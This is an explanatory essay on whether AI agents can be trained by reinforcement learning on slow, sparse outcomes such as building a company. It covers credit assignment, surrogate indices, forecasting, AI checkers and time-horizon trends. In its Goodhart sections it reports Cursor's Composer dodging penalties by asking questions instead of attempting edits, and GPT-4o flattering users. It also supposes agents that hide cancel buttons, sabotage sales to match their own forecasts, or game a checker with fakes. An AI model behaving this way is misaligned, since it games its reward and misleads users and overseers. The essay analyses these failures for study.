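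In 2020, Ruosong Wang, Simon Du and colleagues proved them wrong in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* The number of attempts their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In 2021, Yuanzhi Li, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang showed that the number of attempts needn't grow with the number of steps at all.

A toy example shows how this can happen. An agent has to pass through 20 rooms, each with two doors. One door leads onward and the other ends the attempt, and the only prize is in the last room. An agent that guesses whole routes at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the prize on each attempt. But an agent that remembers where it failed learns one wrong door from every failure, so it fails at most 20 times before it reaches the prize. The reward comes equally late for both agents, but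 the second also uses what it sees on the way.

The theorems assume that the rules of the task stay fixed and that the agent can always see which situation it is in. Neither is true of a company. Even under these assumptions, the number of attempts needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of situations. A company described by 20 yes-or-no facts would have more than a million possible situations, and even a corner shop takes more than 20 facts to describe. The proofs also cover the number of attempts, not how long each one takes. If a maths problem and a company both took 100 attempts to master, the attempts at the maths problem could be finished in a morning, while each attempt at the company could take years.

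So a long task is hard to learn because of the number of different situations, how little the agent learns before the end, and the wait for the outcome, not merely because it is long.

### What the 2026 methods achieve

Researchers have spent much of 2026 trying to help models learn more from rare and late rewards. One obvious target is groups of attempts at the same problem that all fail. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with such groups and a model's relative performance. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a weaker model fails more often, but these groups still waste computation.

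One remedy is to start the model partway through the task. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the first part of a known solution and lets it complete the rest. With ordinary GRPO, the model solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems when it had 16 tries at each. Supplying part of the solution let it learn from a substantial fraction of the training problems it had been unable to solve. The business equivalent would be to hand an agent a company already worth $700 million. This would shorten the wait but make each attempt far more expensive, and the agent would get no practice at the hard early years.

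Another remedy is to stop unpromising attempts early. *Selective Rollout* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with groups of eight attempts. The share of attempts from which the agent learned nothing fell from about 40% to 28%, and the method saved 14% of the agent's steps. About one in five of its decisions to stop was wrong. Investors do something similar when they refuse a struggling start-up more money. This saves capital, but they still have to wait to see how the remaining start-ups turn out.

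For companies, the most promising idea may be to have the AI learn from its failures. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a programming problem on which all eight of a model's attempts failed. Four ran out of space before running any code, a fifth was cut off after one failed call, and three ran code built on a wrong approach. With GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these attempts because all eight scored zero. The paper's method gives a "teacher" version of the model an account of what went wrong and trains the ordinary version to behave more like the teacher. Sixteen bankrupt companies would also offer plenty to learn from, even though their scores were identical.

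Other methods divide credit among the steps of an attempt. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a score for the whole attempt with a score for each step, and weights them according to the probability the model assigned to its own response. This method had the highest average success rates among those compared on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the model review its steps after the outcome is known and judge which ones mattered. The model may credit the wrong steps, as business biographers can when they explain a company's success. Zhang treats such judgements as stand-ins for a decision's real effect until someone checks them against actual reruns.

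Finer scores can even make training worse. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that with few attempts, a rare action that happened to precede a success gets far too much credit. If one company in 16 succeeds and it was the only one with free shipping, free shipping will get too much credit even if it contributed nothing. The proposed remedy is to reduce the credit for actions that the agent has seldom tried. This is sensible, but with only 16 companies it would reduce the credit for almost every action.

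ALFWorld and WebShop are simulations that a developer can restart at will, so success on them doesn't show that these methods would work when outcomes take years. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) points out that credit methods mostly redistribute an external reward. For a company, there would be no reward to redistribute until year seven. In October, *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) still listed sparse and delayed rewards, costly interaction and unstable training among the field's open problems.

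### Can a developer get round the wait?

The 7,000-year estimate already assumes that all 1,024 companies in an update run side by side, so running more at once doesn't shorten it. Starting all million together would bring in every result after seven years, but the untrained model would have made the decisions at every company. The developer would learn which of the model's existing behaviors work best, but not what an improved version might try.

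Developers can relax this order somewhat. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 updates, so only one update in 16 had to wait for fresh attempts. In the company example, this would cut 7,000 years to about 440. A bolder developer could start a new batch of companies every week without waiting for the earlier ones. Results would then arrive weekly from year seven, and the thousandth update would come after about 26 years.

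But each result would reflect the decisions of a model that was seven years out of date. GRPO corrects for small differences between the old model and the new one by comparing how likely each is to produce the same text. After hundreds of updates, the two may behave so differently that the old attempts are poor evidence about the new model. The 7,000-year figure is therefore too pessimistic for a developer willing to learn from old results, though 26 years would still be a very long time in this industry.

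Better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from each attempt, would change these estimates far more. If 1,000 companies were enough instead of a million, the cost would fall to $1 billion. Training in ten rounds would still take 70 years, so the number of rounds matters more to the wait than the number of companies. Dwarkesh Patel describes current models as about a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. His example of progress is EfficientZero, which would probably beat a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. It does this by playing dozens of imagined games for every real step, but an economy is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

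The best reply to these calculations is that people learn to run companies from very few attempts, and many good founders have started only one. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked whether each increase in the length of tasks would take ten times more computation. Schulman, who then led the later stages of model training at OpenAI, expected longer tasks to take more computation to train. But he doubted that people use different mental processes to plan for next month and for ten years ahead, or that they do it by reinforcement learning over the whole period. He thought people describe the future in words, make a plan and work on the next step, and that models might do the same.

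Evidence on founders supports him. In data from Gompers and colleagues, founders who had failed once did hardly better at their next attempt than beginners. If founders learned mainly from the final outcome, failing should have helped them more than that. Good founders must get most of their skill elsewhere, such as from earlier jobs, other people's advice and the thousands of small surprises in an ordinary year. A founder can learn from a refused sales call the same day, and the 0.08 bits include none of this information.

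A model could learn from such surprises too. Patel discusses a technique called on-policy self-distillation, in which a developer trains the basic model to make the same predictions as a copy that has just been through a long work session. The developer doesn't need a final score, and the model gets feedback on every token. But the copy must have drawn the right conclusions from its session. An agent that won its first hundred customers by charging too little would probably conclude that low prices work, and it could pass that lesson to later versions for years before the company ran out of money.

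## Can earlier or cheaper signals stand in for the final outcome?

An investor can judge a start-up after six months by how many customers have stayed and what they pay, rather than waiting seven years for the final outcome. A developer could train an agent on the same figures. The 7,000-year estimate was based on an agent that learns nothing until its company reaches a billion dollars or fails. A proxy signal is an earlier or cheaper measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. A good one would remove most of the wait, but it has to stay informative after a developer has trained an AI to raise it.

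### Six months of data in place of seven years

Economists have a similar problem when they want to know whether a job-training course still helps people nine years later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into a prediction of the final outcome. The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment and shows who received the treatment, but has only early results. The other has both early results and final outcomes, but doesn't show who was treated. Researchers use the second dataset to estimate how strongly each early result predicts the final outcome, then use those estimates to predict final outcomes in the experiment.

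Suppose researchers draw lots to give an AI pricing agent to 100 of 200 young companies. In the records of older start-ups, each extra percentage point of customers who stayed for six months went with $400,000 more in company value at year seven. Each extra $1,000 of monthly revenue went with another $100,000. After six months, the companies with the agent have kept 5 points more of their customers and earn $20,000 more a month. The predicted effect is

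(5 × $0.4 million) + (20 × $0.1 million) = $4 million per company

and the researchers have it six and a half years early.

The prediction is right only under three assumptions. The companies with and without the agent must be comparable, which the lottery ensures. The agent must affect the final value only through retention and revenue, an assumption called surrogacy. The link between early figures and final value must be the same for the new companies as for the old ones. Suppose the agent won its extra revenue by making promises the companies couldn't keep, and the resulting lawsuits cost each company $5 million in year four. The index still predicts a gain of $4 million, but the true effect is a loss of $1 million. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy can't be tested with these two datasets alone. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust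 Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a similar reversal, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

The method has worked well in places where researchers could check it. Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to recover them from early results there and records from the other three sites. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to come close to the nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting. (The index can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out nine years of unrelated luck.)

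Businesses use the method too. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), on experiments at Netflix, concludes that the extra tests a company can run with short trials are probably worth more than the reliability it gains from long ones. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to the start-up example. After the first month, its index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But choosing whom to target using only revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice, even though the goal was later revenue from the same customers.

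Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Building one for start-ups would be slow because each entry needs about seven years of outcomes. In 2026, the newest complete records would come from companies founded around 2019, before anyone could run a company with AI agents.

### Updating the odds before the end

In reinforcement learning, a late outcome can be replaced by a value estimate, which is a prediction, made partway through an attempt, of how the attempt will end. A Go program can estimate its chance of winning after 50 moves and learn from a move that lowers that estimate, without waiting for the game to finish.

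In March, the training software might estimate that a company has a 2% chance of reaching a billion dollars. In April, after the company's largest customers renew, the estimate might rise to 3%. The software can credit the extra percentage point to the decisions made in between. It can also raise its estimate for companies that look as this one did in March, since the increase suggests their prospects were slightly better than estimated. With enough companies, the final outcomes also improve the estimates for the early months.

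The estimates still have to be based on how companies actually turn out at some point. If the software wrongly treats press coverage as a sign of success, it will reward the agent for getting coverage until enough companies have failed for the error to be corrected. Start-ups already have human value estimates, since each funding round records what an investor thinks the company's future is worth, but an agent trained on those prices would learn to please investors.

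A method for forecasting news events gets part of the same benefit. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on what will happen. The model searched for evidence and made forecasts on several dates before each event was settled, using only articles available by each date, so each outcome could be used to score almost four forecasts on average. On a separate set of events, the model's error score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. Training on several dates worked better than training on one.

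Ye and colleagues also found a fault in the standard training formula that would matter for start-ups. GRPO, described in the previous section, divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. They prove that this division can change which forecast gets the highest reward. For an event with a true chance of 10%, their result implies that training would push a correct forecast of 10% towards about 1% if the group is large and its forecasts are close together. An AI trained this way would be far too sure that every start-up will fail. Ye and colleagues fix this by leaving out the division.

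### Learning from cases that have already ended

A developer can test a model's forecasts without waiting by using old questions whose outcomes are already known. The developer gives the model only the information people had at the time, then scores its answer immediately. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

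In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 such questions. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. This is good evidence that models can learn judgement from past outcomes, at least for events that were days or weeks away.

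*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looked for its own evidence while it trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The paper reports that the model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 to 0.256 (lower is better), but both would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those on which the market was undecided, and training did reduce the model's calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right) by 31%. Even so, the market's own prices were much more accurate than either model, scoring 0.189.

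A model tested on old cases may remember how they turned out. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a faint memory inflates the score. In the paper's analysis, memory moves the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. Suppose that, without memory of the outcome, a model would have given a company a 20% chance of success, and the company succeeded. The squared error would be 0.8², or 0.64. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.4², or 0.16.

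The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison of earlier and later events on five leading models, using only events the models could not have memorised. Four still failed, because models have more information about the period just before their training data ends. With better methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that had looked suspicious. Leakage is a real danger, but a gap in scores doesn't prove that it occurred.

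Web search can also leak information about later events, even when it returns only older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that date only because of what happened on January 6, 2021. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids remembered answers by training on questions about events that haven't happened yet, but it has to store each prediction and wait for the event before updating the model.

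The problem is worse for start-ups, whose outcomes take years to settle. Turtel and colleagues could use events from after their model's training data ended because those events were settled within weeks. To do the same with an outcome that takes eight years, a developer in 2026 would need a model whose training data ended in 2018, and language models from that year weren't capable of the task.

In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tried hiding the founders' identities instead. The benchmark contains 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. The model receives a summary of the founder's education and career before starting the company, without names, places or exact dates, and predicts success or failure.

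Removing these details made the founders much harder to identify. In a sample of 300 successful founders, a model with web search identified 77% before the full clean-up and 15% after it. A model without web access went from 17% to 1%. Scores also fell, with OpenAI's o3 finding 20.6% of the successful founders in the less anonymous version but only 7.0% in the final one. Chen and colleagues suspect that this drop came more from models no longer recognising people than from the loss of useful detail.

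On the final version of the benchmark, 29.1% of the founders GPT-4o picked were successful, compared with 9% of all the founders in it. That is 3.2 times the average, while leading venture firms achieve 2.9 times the average in the real market. The comparison is loose because only about 1.9% of real start-ups reach this level of success and investors can't choose from all of them. If GPT-4o kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in the real market, about 7% of its picks would succeed, compared with 5.6% for the leading firms. That would be useful to an investor, although GPT-4o missed five in six of the successful founders.

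Better models may not help much, because a career history contains only so much information. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, ran more than 120 experiments on the benchmark and found that 84% of successful founders had never sold a company or taken one public. On every measure available, they looked like the founders who failed. The data contain nothing about the idea, the market or the timing. (Ihlamur reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning leads the public ranking, so there was at least some room above the early scores.)

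Even a perfect score would show only that an AI can choose founders. The AI makes its prediction before the founder has set a price or hired anyone, so training on this task could make it a better investor without making it a better founder. A developer could add records of what each company did, but according to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, records that omit something important can't always show whether a decision helped.

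### Judges that check the work

A founder's ordinary work includes many tasks that someone can check within an hour, such as totaling an invoice. Two systems from October 2026 use AI to do that checking.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a checker called Sauron that uses a list of criteria for a task to examine both the finished product and the log of what the agent did. One part searches for evidence and makes claims about it. A second part checks each claim against the source, and a third accepts a verdict only if confirmed claims support it. In one example, an agent had replied that a spending report was up to date. The saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but according to the log, the agent had retrieved a figure of $1,832.48.

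The researchers tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. It scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of failures a checker catches with the share of its reported failures that are real. The next-best checker, Gandalf, scored 0.92 and cost 30% more. In a second test, the researchers planted faults in 637 tasks. Sauron caught 97% of them and wrongly reported faults in 2% of the versions without any. Checking cost about $3 per task in the first test. At the same price per action, checking all 35,000 decisions over a company's seven years would cost about $5,000.

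*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a model check its own work without a list of criteria. The model attempts a task ten times. One copy of the model then looks for where the attempts differ and checks the source files to see which is right. Another tries to disprove the points on which all ten agree. A third weighs the evidence, picks the best attempt and revises it.

On one set of tasks in banking, law and consulting, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong, which leaves many errors for the second copy to find. That figure measures, for one model, the problem Catalini warned about, that AIs with the same assumptions will share the same mistakes. Across five benchmarks, picking the best attempt raised average scores by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash, at $1.44 per task, and by 4.1 points with Claude Opus 4.8, at $3.92 per task. With revision, which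 costs about three times as much as picking, the gains rose to 6.2 and 6.4 points. These prices exclude the ten attempts. The team spent more than $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so making ten attempts costs far more than choosing between them.

Both systems make checking cheap enough for training, but neither team has yet trained a model on the results, and VeriHarness doesn't produce a score for each attempt. Both systems also check only certain kinds of fact. Sauron could confirm that an agent had consulted the sales figures before halving a price, but someone would still have to decide whether halving it was wise. If a person writes "prices must stay above cost" into the criteria, the agent will learn that person's theory of business, which may be wrong for a company that needs to grow quickly.

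### Feedback from a product in use

Customers can judge a product in ways that no list of criteria covers. Cursor, the coding tool that SpaceX agreed to buy, trains some of its models on what its users do, including Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In September 2025 the company said that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took only 1.5 to 2 hours.

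Cursor explained the reward with an example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is q, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

so the model gains by speaking up only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept. Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often.

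In 2026 Cursor extended this approach to its coding agent, Composer, and released new versions as often as every five hours. Cursor reported that it had to change the reward because Composer had learned to avoid penalties by asking users clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits.

A supplier of business agents could copy the method. If 100,000 small firms used its agent, it would see refused sales calls and late payments every day, and the agent would probably become good at sales calls. But the supplier would still have to wait years to learn which firms had chosen the right market, and it would get far fewer of those results from 100,000 firms than Cursor gets feedback signals in a minute.

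### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Composer's questions are an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A treatment can improve a proxy while worsening the final outcome. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to reduce. Of the 755 patients who received them, 63 died during an average follow-up of about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. In the terms of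 the surrogate index, the drugs affected survival other than through the extra beats, since they could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms.

OpenAI had a milder failure in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was reasonable because users generally like helpful answers, but they also like praise. Although the updated model had looked good in tests with a small number of users, it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said that the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

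Proxies can still be useful despite Goodhart's law. Suppose an early index explains half of the variation in companies' final value, and an investor picks the best-scoring of 1,000 ordinary business plans. If the scores follow a bell curve, that plan's index will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and its expected final value will be about 2.3 above. This is somewhat lower than the index alone would suggest, but still excellent.

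Training on the index is more dangerous because an AI can find plans that hardly anyone in the records had tried. Suppose older companies raised retention mostly by improving their products, and each percentage point took 100 hours of work. An agent discovers that hiding the cancel button raises retention by 10 points in one hour. If its reward is retention, hiding the button earns a thousand times as much reward per hour as improving the product. At the earlier rate of $400,000 per point, the index would also predict a gain of $4 million. The old records couldn't reveal this problem because their high retention came from satisfied customers. The index assumes that new companies resemble the old ones, and training on it has made that assumption false.

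An AI judge is vulnerable to the same problem. If Sauron misses 3% of faults and an agent can produce thousands of slightly different false reports, some will go undetected. If one undetected fake passes in a group of 16 attempts and the other 15 fail, GRPO would give the fake its largest advantage, +3.87, and training would make that kind of fake more common. Sanayei and colleagues included simulated cheating among their planted faults, but they tested Sauron on a fixed set of attempts, which is easier than catching an agent that gets a million chances to learn what the checker overlooks.

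A developer can make such failures less likely by keeping some measurements out of the reward and checking whether they still improve. If retention and customer complaints both rise, something is wrong. Complaints stop working as a separate check once the developer adds them to the reward.

### Wu's objection and Patel's reply

In November 2026, Cindy Wu and Dwarkesh Patel debated whether AI research can avoid this problem. Besides her objection about turning fuzzy concepts into targets, Wu argued that data and practice environments largely determine what counts as a good score. She accused Patel of skipping this hard part by assuming that AI will automate the data too.

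Patel's main example, a model's error in predicting unseen text, is quick to measure and hard to game. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 25%, its error on that word is 2 bits, and if it gives 50%, the error is 1 bit. Unless the model has seen the test text beforehand, it can lower its error only by predicting better, not by flattering or misleading people.

Patel added that improvements in AI tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. Real advances usually improve many scores, which makes it easier to spot a change that improves only one.

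Patel described a study he had paid for, which compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, which supports Wu's view that data accounts for much of the progress. Patel said the data improved mostly through filtering text and generating artificial text. He argued that AI researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do AI research could presumably do it too.

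Wu's objection is stronger for the later stages of training, when developers want a model to do a job well and have to define "well". Patel himself said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. A low error on unseen text didn't guarantee that the model could do that job.

### Is there an equally good proxy for building a company?

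The closest equivalent to predicting unseen text would be for an agent to forecast its company's sales, cancellations and costs for the next month. The forecast could be scored against the accounts a few weeks later. Founders who understand their business ought to be good at this, and Ye and colleagues describe a method that could be used to train for it. But unlike a language model predicting text, an agent running a company can change the outcome it is predicting. If it is rewarded for accurate forecasts, it could predict low sales and then, if necessary, turn away a large order to make the forecast come true.

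The developer could use one model to make the forecasts and another to run the company, so that the forecaster has no power to make its predictions come true. But if the forecaster's estimates were used as value estimates to train the model running the company, that model would learn to do whatever impressed the forecaster.

Cash profit is harder to game because an agent can't hide its costs if a checker compares the accounts with the bank's records. It works best as a proxy for small, steady businesses such as corner shops, where this month's profit is close to what the owner wants, but the billion-dollar test doesn't cover those businesses. Monthly profit is a much worse guide for a company trying to reach a billion dollars. An agent rewarded for it would stop product development immediately, since salaries are due now and the new product might not sell for three years.

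## Do skills learned on quickly checked tasks carry over to slow ones?

Finding a good proxy for a company's success would matter much less if an AI could learn to run a company without practising on companies. A model might learn to plan, notice its own mistakes and change course while solving maths problems and repairing software, then apply the same skills to pricing and hiring. Developers could then train it without starting a million companies or waiting 7,000 years, although proving that it could run a company well would still take years.

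If skills learned on quickly checked tasks don't carry over to slow ones, slow and costly checking limits the ability itself, and AI will get better at business only as fast as businesses produce results.

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked which hard problems beyond mathematics and code have answers a computer can grade, and how much practice on graded problems improves performance on everything else. She thought that rapid progress required a favourable answer to at least one of these questions. For companies, the proxies only partly solve the grading problem, so a lot depends on how well skills learned on graded problems carry over.

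### Tasks that take a person a week

The most cited evidence of general progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation estimates the human time for every task, lets the model try them all, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form:

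chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 10-hour tasks, half of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take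 a person about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a 40-hour week to seven working years, or about 14,000 hours, in two and a half years. That is a 350-fold increase. If the company needed 100 people for those seven years, the total would be 1.4 million hours, which would take only two more years to reach. By this extrapolation, an AI could do a billion-dollar company's worth of work by about 2031, with a 50% chance of success.

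Companies differ from METR's tasks in more than length, which the calculation ignores. The original tasks are mostly software jobs whose results a computer can score. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence that models can handle more steps, but it doesn't show that they can manage when nobody can score the result for years. Nor does it clearly show that skills transfer from short tasks to long ones, because developers can also train models on long software tasks.

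The measurements are also becoming less reliable. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Cotra notes that METR had to guess the human time for many of the long tasks. Her 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks but warns that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The problem is again the cost of verification. If METR paid three experts $100 an hour to do a task that takes a working year, timing that one task would cost $600,000 and take a year.

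The trend in AI time horizons has held up better than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 26 AIs, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so part of the early growth took relatively little improvement in AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of human time, which gives some support for extrapolating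 the trend.

### What carries over from mathematics and code

Toner gives more direct evidence of transfer. Before developers began training models to reason, researchers found that adding code to a model's training data made it better at logic problems that involved no code. Later models, trained heavily on mathematics and programming, learned to break problems into parts, and to notice mistakes and try again. Both habits could also help an agent run a company, for example when a supplier goes bankrupt.

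She guessed that this spillover would be real but incomplete. A model would still need practice in a new field, but perhaps only hundreds or thousands of examples selected by people. She didn't know how broad each field could be. One set of examples might cover all of "manage an online business", or a developer might need separate sets for jobs as small as booking a flight. This matters for training a model to build a company. Somebody could assemble a thousand examples of running an online shop for a year, although the dataset would be expensive. It would be much harder to assemble a thousand examples for every decision a founder might face.

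In September 2026, three researchers who train models discussed the same question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast: John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. In the episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge says that models already generalise from reinforcement learning in practice.

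Millidge also explained why reinforcement learning had worked better than most people expected. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's Chinese account of the discussion, reports that he thinks training on large amounts of artificially generated reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way before reinforcement learning starts. A model that learns by copying worked examples has to match every word, including many that don't matter. Reinforcement learning adds only the information that matters, which is whether the answer was right. This is a reasonable reply to Ord's calculation that reinforcement learning supplies very few bits, because a few bits can improve a model a lot if it already has most of the ability and only needs to learn when to use it.

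It's unclear whether skills learned on quickly checked tasks help with building companies. A model can train on a vast amount of mathematical reasoning because computers can generate it and discard the wrong answers. They can generate business plans just as fast, but they can't identify the bad ones.

Patel's November forecast for 2030 relies on indirect transfer. He expects automated AI research to produce models that learn any job faster, but he doesn't expect skill at proving theorems to turn directly into skill at selling software. There is some evidence that this process has started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and OpenAI warned that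 research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments suggested.

### Practice data that doesn't exist yet

The most developed argument against this kind of forecast came out six months earlier, in Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he denies that the resulting AI will quickly be good at everything else. One of his examples of what it won't be able to do is manage a Fortune 500 company.

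Reed starts from the observation that models seem to get good at whatever they get to practise. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI laboratories, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a model. Reed reasons that laboratories wouldn't need to buy these environments if skills spread easily. He quotes Patel, who, before changing his mind in November, also took the laboratories' spending as a hint that "these models will continue to fare poorly at generalising".

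Reed considers programming a special case because its written record is the work itself. A model that predicts the next line of a program is already doing a programmer's job. For most other work, the record consists of descriptions and advice. A model trained on every founder's memoir is like a chess program trained on commentary instead of games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no public archive records, step by step, how founders raised money.

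Better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, since a model can't learn from records that nobody has. Reed thinks simulation wouldn't solve it either, because simulated customers reflect only what the designer thought customers want, while real customers often don't know what they'll pay for until someone offers it to them. He takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge that no planner could have gathered beforehand. An AI that improved by practicing on simulated customers would get better at scoring well in the simulation. Reed calls this imagined outcome a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

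The argument about customers is strong, but it proves less than Reed wants. Human founders don't know what customers want on their first day either. They learn it by selling things, and most manage with the experience of one company. An AI could do the same, provided it learned from customers as quickly as a good founder does. Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that an AI confined to a data centre could invent a system that learns that quickly, because it would have no real problems to test one on. That seems too strong. A researcher could compare learning methods on unfamiliar games, or on scientific data that the model has never seen, and people acquire much of their own ability to learn at school, without dealing with customers.

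Reed is also arguing about an AI that has little contact with the economy. He expects very capable AI to arrive eventually, through slow and expensive use in real businesses, and says this would be "great news". The company test already has an agent deal with real customers, so his argument is a reason to expect the first attempts to go badly, but it doesn't rule out later success.

### The gap between practice and work

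Robotics engineers have long faced a similar problem, called the sim-to-real gap. A robot that walks perfectly in a simulator may fall over on a real floor because the simulator modelled friction or balance slightly wrong. The gap varies a lot by task. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the start-up Figure trained a robot to walk entirely in simulation and found that it could walk in reality "with no tweaks or changes". The approach works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks this explains why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not the work of salespeople or architects, and he doesn't expect the disruption that others predict for 2027 or 2028.

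On the September panel, Patel asked which technical obstacle would most likely explain a lack of superintelligence by 2036. Millidge answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment without those skills carrying over to real work. He added, "I think this is unlikely." Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people for about a month, then starts to seem dumb as they discover where its judgement is weak, and said this might repeat more often than expected. Both men were describing how things could go wrong, not predicting that they would. According to 张, Schulman thinks AI may surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer within three or four years.

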